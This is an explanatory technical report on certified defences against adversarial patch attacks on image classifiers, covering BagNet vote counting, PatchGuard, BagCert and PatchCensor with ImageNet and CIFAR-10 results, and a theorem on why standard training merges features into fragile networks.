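Along one axis of the image, let the patch be p pixels wide and each receptive field r pixels wide. Neighbouring fields start s pixels apart, a distance called the stride. A patch that starts at pixel b overlaps every field that starts between pixels b − r + 1 and b + p − 1. This range contains p + r − 1 pixels, and a field starts at only one pixel in every s, so

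affected positions per axis ≤ (p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

Xiang and colleagues use this formula for BagNets, whose stride is 8 pixels. A 32 × 32 pixel patch covers 2% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. For BagNet-17, whose fields are 17 pixels wide, the formula gives (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6. The patch can therefore affect at most 6 × 6 = 36 of the network's 26 × 26 = 676 positions.

Suppose each position casts one vote for one class. The patch can corrupt a vote by moving it from the correct class to a rival, which reduces the correct class's lead over that rival by 2. With 36 corrupted votes, the lead falls by at most 72. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 72 votes, no patch of this size can change the label, whatever its content or location.

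The table repeats the calculation for other receptive fields. The totals for BagNet-9 and BagNet-33 were calculated for this report using the same image size and stride.

| Network | Width of receptive field | Positions a 32-pixel patch can affect | Lead needed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 25 of 729 | More than 50 | 7% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 36 of 676 | More than 72 | 11% |
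| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 64 of 576 | More than 128 | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 49 of 49 | More than 98 | Impossible |

A standard ResNet-50 has a stride of 32 pixels and only 7 by 7 positions in its final feature map. Its receptive fields are wider than the image, so a patch may affect all 49 positions. Each changed vote can reduce the leading class's margin by two, so a certificate would require a lead of more than 98 votes, but there are only 49 votes in total. Counting votes therefore can't certify any image, though this doesn't prove that a patch can fool the network on every image.

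### Sums, maxima and clipping

A patch can corrupt only a limited number of scores, but that limit doesn't restrict how large those scores can become. If the classifier sums scores without capping them, a single score of 1,000 for "car" outweighs all 640 positions that the patch can't reach, even if each favours "boat" by 1 point.

Taking the maximum is no safer, even with a cap on each score. One corrupted position can raise the wrong class to the cap, and the correct class can't score higher than that. ProtoPNet adds up the maxima of several prototypes, typically ten per class, but 36 corrupted positions are more than enough to give all ten a perfect match. PIP-Net has the same problem, even though it caps each match at 1. Certifying these networks by counting would therefore require both a small receptive field and a rule that makes the score depend on the number of supporting positions.

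Clipping protects a sum by limiting each score. Clipped BagNet, a 2020 method that Xiang and colleagues compare with their own, replaces every score u with tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. Each corrupted position can then give a rival class at most a 2-point lead over the correct one. The patch cannot change the label if the correct class leads by more than 72 points across the unaffected positions.

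Clipping also weakens genuine evidence. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, Xiang and colleagues found that limiting scores to between 0 and 5 reduced BagNet-17's accuracy from 95.9% to 87.9% and BagNet-9's from 92.5% to 73.8%. ResNet-50 lost only 0.6 percentage points. The BagNets lost more because many of the small squares they score show nothing useful, so the few informative ones need large scores to outweigh the rest.

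### Voting with attention to location

Derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, has a network classify an image many times, each time from one small region, and picks the class with the most votes. It certifies the result only if the winning class leads by more than twice the number of votes that a patch can affect.

This rule is stricter than necessary because it ignores where the votes are. Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of eleven votes, in which C is correct and W is wrong:

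C C W C C W C C W C C

The patch can corrupt any three neighbouring votes. The correct label leads by 8 − 3 = 5 votes, which is less than the required 6, so the simple rule cannot certify the label. But any three neighbouring votes include one that is already wrong, so the patch can turn only two correct votes. This leaves 6 correct votes and 5 wrong ones, so the label is still safe.

In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) turned this observation into a general test. For each possible patch location, the test removes the votes that the patch could affect and calculates the lead among the remaining votes. The image passes if this lead always exceeds the number of removed votes. On ImageNet, switching to this test raised the certified accuracy of their network, BagCert, from 18.9% to 22.9% without any change to the network.

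### PatchGuard's masking

An attacker who can corrupt only a few positions has to give them very high scores to win. PatchGuard, the defence of Xiang and colleagues, removes such concentrations of evidence:

1. It sets negative scores to zero, since an attacker could use them to cancel the evidence for the correct class.
2. For each class separately, it slides a window over the grid of scores and finds the place where the total is highest. The window is as large as the area that a patch can affect, such as 6 by 6 positions.
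3. It deletes the scores in that window and adds up the rest.
4. The class with the highest remaining total becomes the label.

In an example with invented numbers, a patch covers an area that had contributed 20 points to "boat" and 5 to "car", and it produces a very large car score.

| Stage | Boat | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 30 |
| After the attack | 80 | 10,025 |
| After deletion of each class's highest window | 62 | 25 |

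The car total can't exceed 25, the evidence from the rest of the photograph, even if a more cautious attacker keeps the car score low so that PatchGuard deletes a different window. PatchGuard always deletes the window with the highest total, which must contain at least as many points as the patch added.

The correct class can lose evidence twice, because the patch may erase one window (20 points in this example) and the defence then deletes the strongest remaining window (18 points). To certify an image, a program compares this worst case for the correct class with the upper limit for every other class, at every patch location. A 6 by 6 window has 21 × 21 = 441 possible positions on BagNet-17's grid.

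On ordinary images, masking a window rarely changes the predicted label, because evidence for the object usually remains elsewhere. PatchGuard lowered BagNet-17's clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on ImageNette. An object that fits inside one or two windows is harder to classify, because the patch and the mask together can remove all the evidence for it.

### Training for certification

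Standard training does not reward a network for spreading its evidence widely enough for its predictions to be certified. Xiang and colleagues therefore continued training BagNet-17 while masking the window with the strongest evidence for the correct class. For patches covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, this raised certified accuracy from 13.3% to 26.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

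Metzen and Yatsura built the certificate into the training of BagCert from the start. At each position, BagCert answers yes or no for every class, so a single position may support several classes or none. The answers are all 0 or 1, and no position can dominate the sum. Training minimises

loss = −min(lead / number of positions, M)

where the lead is the difference between the correct class and its closest rival. The constant M sets the lead at which the network gains nothing from further improvement. It corresponds to twice the largest number of votes that the developers want the network to be able to lose.

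The yes-or-no step has no useful gradient, so during training the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. A similar step made ROCK's attack results hard to interpret, but BagCert's certificate doesn't have this problem because its proof relies on counting votes, not on an attack failing.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against patches of 5 by 5 pixels. It certified all 10,000 test images in about 43 seconds, compared with 788 seconds for derandomized smoothing with square regions.

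### Guaranteed detection

The methods described so far guarantee the correct label. A detection method guarantees only that a patch can't cause a wrong label without triggering a warning. This is easier to achieve because the system doesn't always have to return a label.

*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) presents a detection method for vision transformers that tests whether the label depends on any one area of the image. The transformer divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most three squares per axis, so a 3 by 3 mask can cover it. PatchCensor runs the network once on the whole image and once for each of the 12 × 12 = 144 possible mask positions. With a mask in place, the unmasked squares can't draw any information from the masked ones. The method accepts the label only if all the runs agree.

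Suppose the classifier is run once with each mask, and every run labels the original photograph correctly. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely, so the label from that run stays the same. If all the runs still agree, they must agree on the correct label. The attacker can trigger a warning by making the runs disagree, but cannot get a wrong label accepted.

Unlike BagNet, the transformer can combine evidence from distant parts of the image, because each run hides only a small area. This helps with small objects. Huang and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 20 pixels across and padded the rest of the frame. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels, PatchCensor's certified accuracy fell from 88.9% to 66.6%. The version of PatchGuard they tested, which classifies images from narrow strips, fell from 53.2% to 10.8%.

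The proof depends on how the network would have classified the original photograph, which a user doesn't have. If the network would misclassify the original with one area hidden, an attacker could put a patch there and try to make all the other runs agree on the same mistake. Agreement among the runs on a new photograph therefore doesn't prove that its label is correct. Huang and colleagues call their guarantee statistical for this reason, and it holds only if new photographs resemble the test images.

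### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table compares results for square patches covering about 2% of an ImageNet photograph. The last column counts only images with a correct label and a certificate. Minority Reports is an earlier detection method that covers each area of the image in turn. Huang and colleagues adapted it for ImageNet by using fewer mask positions and a ResNet-50.

| Method | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
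|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | Correct label | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| BagCert | Correct label | 45.2% | 22.9% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | Correct label | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Minority Reports, adapted | Warning or correct label | 75.5% | 56.3% |
| PatchCensor, no extra training | Warning or correct label | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| PatchCensor, extra training on masked images | Warning or correct label | 82.7% | 69.4% |

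These results date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't show which methods are best in 2026. They are also incomplete for their own period. Huang and colleagues mention PatchCleanser, a related masking method that isn't restricted to transformers, but leave it out of their comparison. They also list PatchGuard with 15.7% certified accuracy, the figure for its weaker version based on image strips.

PatchCensor's clean accuracy overstates how well it works in use because the measure does not account for warnings. Even with extra training, PatchCensor accepted only 75.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and 91.4% of those accepted had the correct label. It would issue a warning for about one unaltered photograph in four. A driver-assistance system that handed over control this often would be of little use, but the rate might be workable for a system that sends doubtful images to a human reviewer.

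Larger patches reduce certified accuracy:

| Patch size | PatchGuard, ImageNet | PatchCensor with extra training, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the image | – | 73.7% |
| 1% | 32.3% | – |
| 2% | 26.0% | 69.4% |
| 3% | 19.7% | – |
| 8.2% | – | 60.5% |
| 25% | – | 45.6% |

When set to guard against patches covering a quarter of the image, PatchCensor accepted fewer than half of the unaltered photographs. Certification is much easier with fewer classes. On ImageNette, which has ten classes, PatchGuard reached 86.7% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image and 50.7% against patches covering 18% (96 by 96 pixels).

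The ImageNette results also show a trade-off in receptive field size. Larger fields provide stronger evidence and better clean accuracy, but they let the patch affect more positions. With 2% patches, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was 82.8% with BagNet-9, 86.7% with BagNet-17 and 86.0% with BagNet-33.

Traffic signs are difficult for PatchCensor, as they were for the compositional networks. Without extra training, it certified only 40.9% of German traffic signs against patches covering 2% of the image, although its clean accuracy was 97.4%. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the sign fills most of the picture, so a mask is likely to hide something important. With extra training, they report 70.3% in one experiment and 83.7% in another for the same patch size.

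### Attacks and errors outside the guarantee

A certificate holds only for the assumed size, number and shape of patches. Splitting a patch into several pieces can greatly increase the number of positions it affects. Eight patches of 11 by 11 pixels cover slightly less area than one patch of 32 by 32 pixels. With BagNet-17, each small patch can affect 4 × 4 = 16 positions, so the eight together can affect 128, compared with 36 for the single large patch. The required lead therefore rises from 72 votes to 256. The compositional networks were also much easier to fool when attackers divided the same area among eight patches.

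Voting rules can allow for several patches by counting all the affected positions, but PatchGuard's window is designed for one connected area. For several patches, Xiang and colleagues suggest either using a window large enough to contain them all or deleting the highest scores one by one, wherever they are. The larger window removes too much of the image when the patches are far apart, and deleting individual scores lowers certified accuracy.

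A patch's shape can matter as much as its area. Metzen and Yatsura tested rectangular patches with an area of 24 pixels on CIFAR-10. BagCert kept at least 40% certified accuracy for every shape. For a version of derandomized smoothing that divides images into vertical strips, certified accuracy fell close to zero when the patch was 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high, because such a patch touches most of the strips.

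A real object can also provide evidence for another class. If a picture shows a car parked beside the boat, the certificate doesn't determine which label is right. The proof covers a wheel, real or printed, only if it fits within the assumed patch area.

A certificate also does not show that the classifier uses sensible evidence. It guarantees that a small area cannot determine the label, but a misleading texture across the whole scene still can. For example, BagNet could collect enough votes for "tench" from a large area of fingers and green background.

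### The feature-averaging theorem

Counting limits the damage from a patch but doesn't explain why ordinary training produces fragile networks. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that for one simple kind of data, gradient descent, the usual training method, merges useful features into a combination that is easy to attack. More detailed labels prevent this. The theorem covers small changes to the whole input, measured by Euclidean length, and doesn't cover patches.

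In this model, each input is a list of d numbers, made by picking one of k clusters at random and adding random noise to its centre. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes. The class "vehicle", for instance, might contain separate clusters for cars, boats and bicycles. The cluster centres all have length √d and are perpendicular to each other, and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters.

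A two-layer network learns to separate the two classes. Half of its neurons add to the score for the first class and half to the score for the second. The weights start very small. When a neuron responds to an example from its own class, each training step adds a little of that example to the neuron's weights. Because cars, boats and bicycles share the label "vehicle", a neuron that responds to all of them does as well in training as one that specialises. Li and colleagues proved that every neuron's weights end up close to a multiple of the sum of its class's cluster centres.

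The resulting network classifies ordinary examples almost perfectly. Ignoring noise and a constant factor, its output for an input x is

output = max(0, sum of μ · x over the first class's centres μ) − max(0, the same sum for the second class)

The output at the centre of a cluster in the first class is d, because that centre contributes d and all the others contribute zero. Suppose each class has k/2 clusters, and an attacker subtracts ε times every centre in the first class from the input and adds ε times every centre in the second. The first class's sum falls to d − εdk/2, and the second's rises to εdk/2. The two are equal when ε = 1/k, so any larger ε reverses the label.

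This attack consists of k perpendicular changes, each of length √d/k, so its total length is √(d/k). With 100 clusters, that is a tenth of the length of a cluster centre. Each change is tiny, but the network adds up their effects.

A network with a separate detector for each cluster would resist this attack. The same changes would lower the correct detector's score by only d/k and raise each other detector's score to only d/k. To change the label, the attacker would have to make one wrong cluster look more likely than the correct one, which requires a change of length comparable to √d. Such a network exists, but gradient descent doesn't find it when the training labels distinguish only the two classes.

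When each cluster has its own label, gradient descent finds a robust solution. The network learns one output per cluster, and each neuron's weights align with the centre of a single cluster. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a robust two-class classifier. Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, so the labels alone don't guarantee robustness, which also depends on the solution gradient descent reaches.

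The proof requires extreme conditions. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, k¹⁰ is ten billion, although the theorem does not specify the constant factor. Li and colleagues chose these conditions to simplify the calculations and say that weaker ones may suffice. They saw the same merging of features in a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions.

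They also trained ResNet-18 networks on real images, dividing CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five and MNIST's handwritten digits into odd and even. Networks trained on all ten labels were more robust on the two-class task than networks trained on only the two group labels. The test used one standard gradient attack, so a stronger attack might reduce the difference.

### From cluster labels to part labels

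Li and colleagues cite the work on part segmenters as consistent with their theory, but the theorem's labels differ from part labels. In the theorem, each example has one feature and one detailed label, as when a dataset labels a vehicle as a car or a boat. A part map labels several features in one image and shows where they are. Real parts are also far from perpendicular, unlike the features in the theorem, since cars and buses both have wheels.

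The experiments on part labels give the theory mixed support. After adversarial training, Sitawarin and colleagues' part models were more accurate and more robust than a ResNet-50. But in the test that varied the labels, a part model trained without part labels was about as robust as one trained with them. Without adversarial training, their part models failed on every attacked photograph. This is consistent with the theorem, which predicts only that an attack needs a larger change. ROCK's advantage over ordinary networks under very small perturbations fits this prediction better, but ROCK also differs from them in design.
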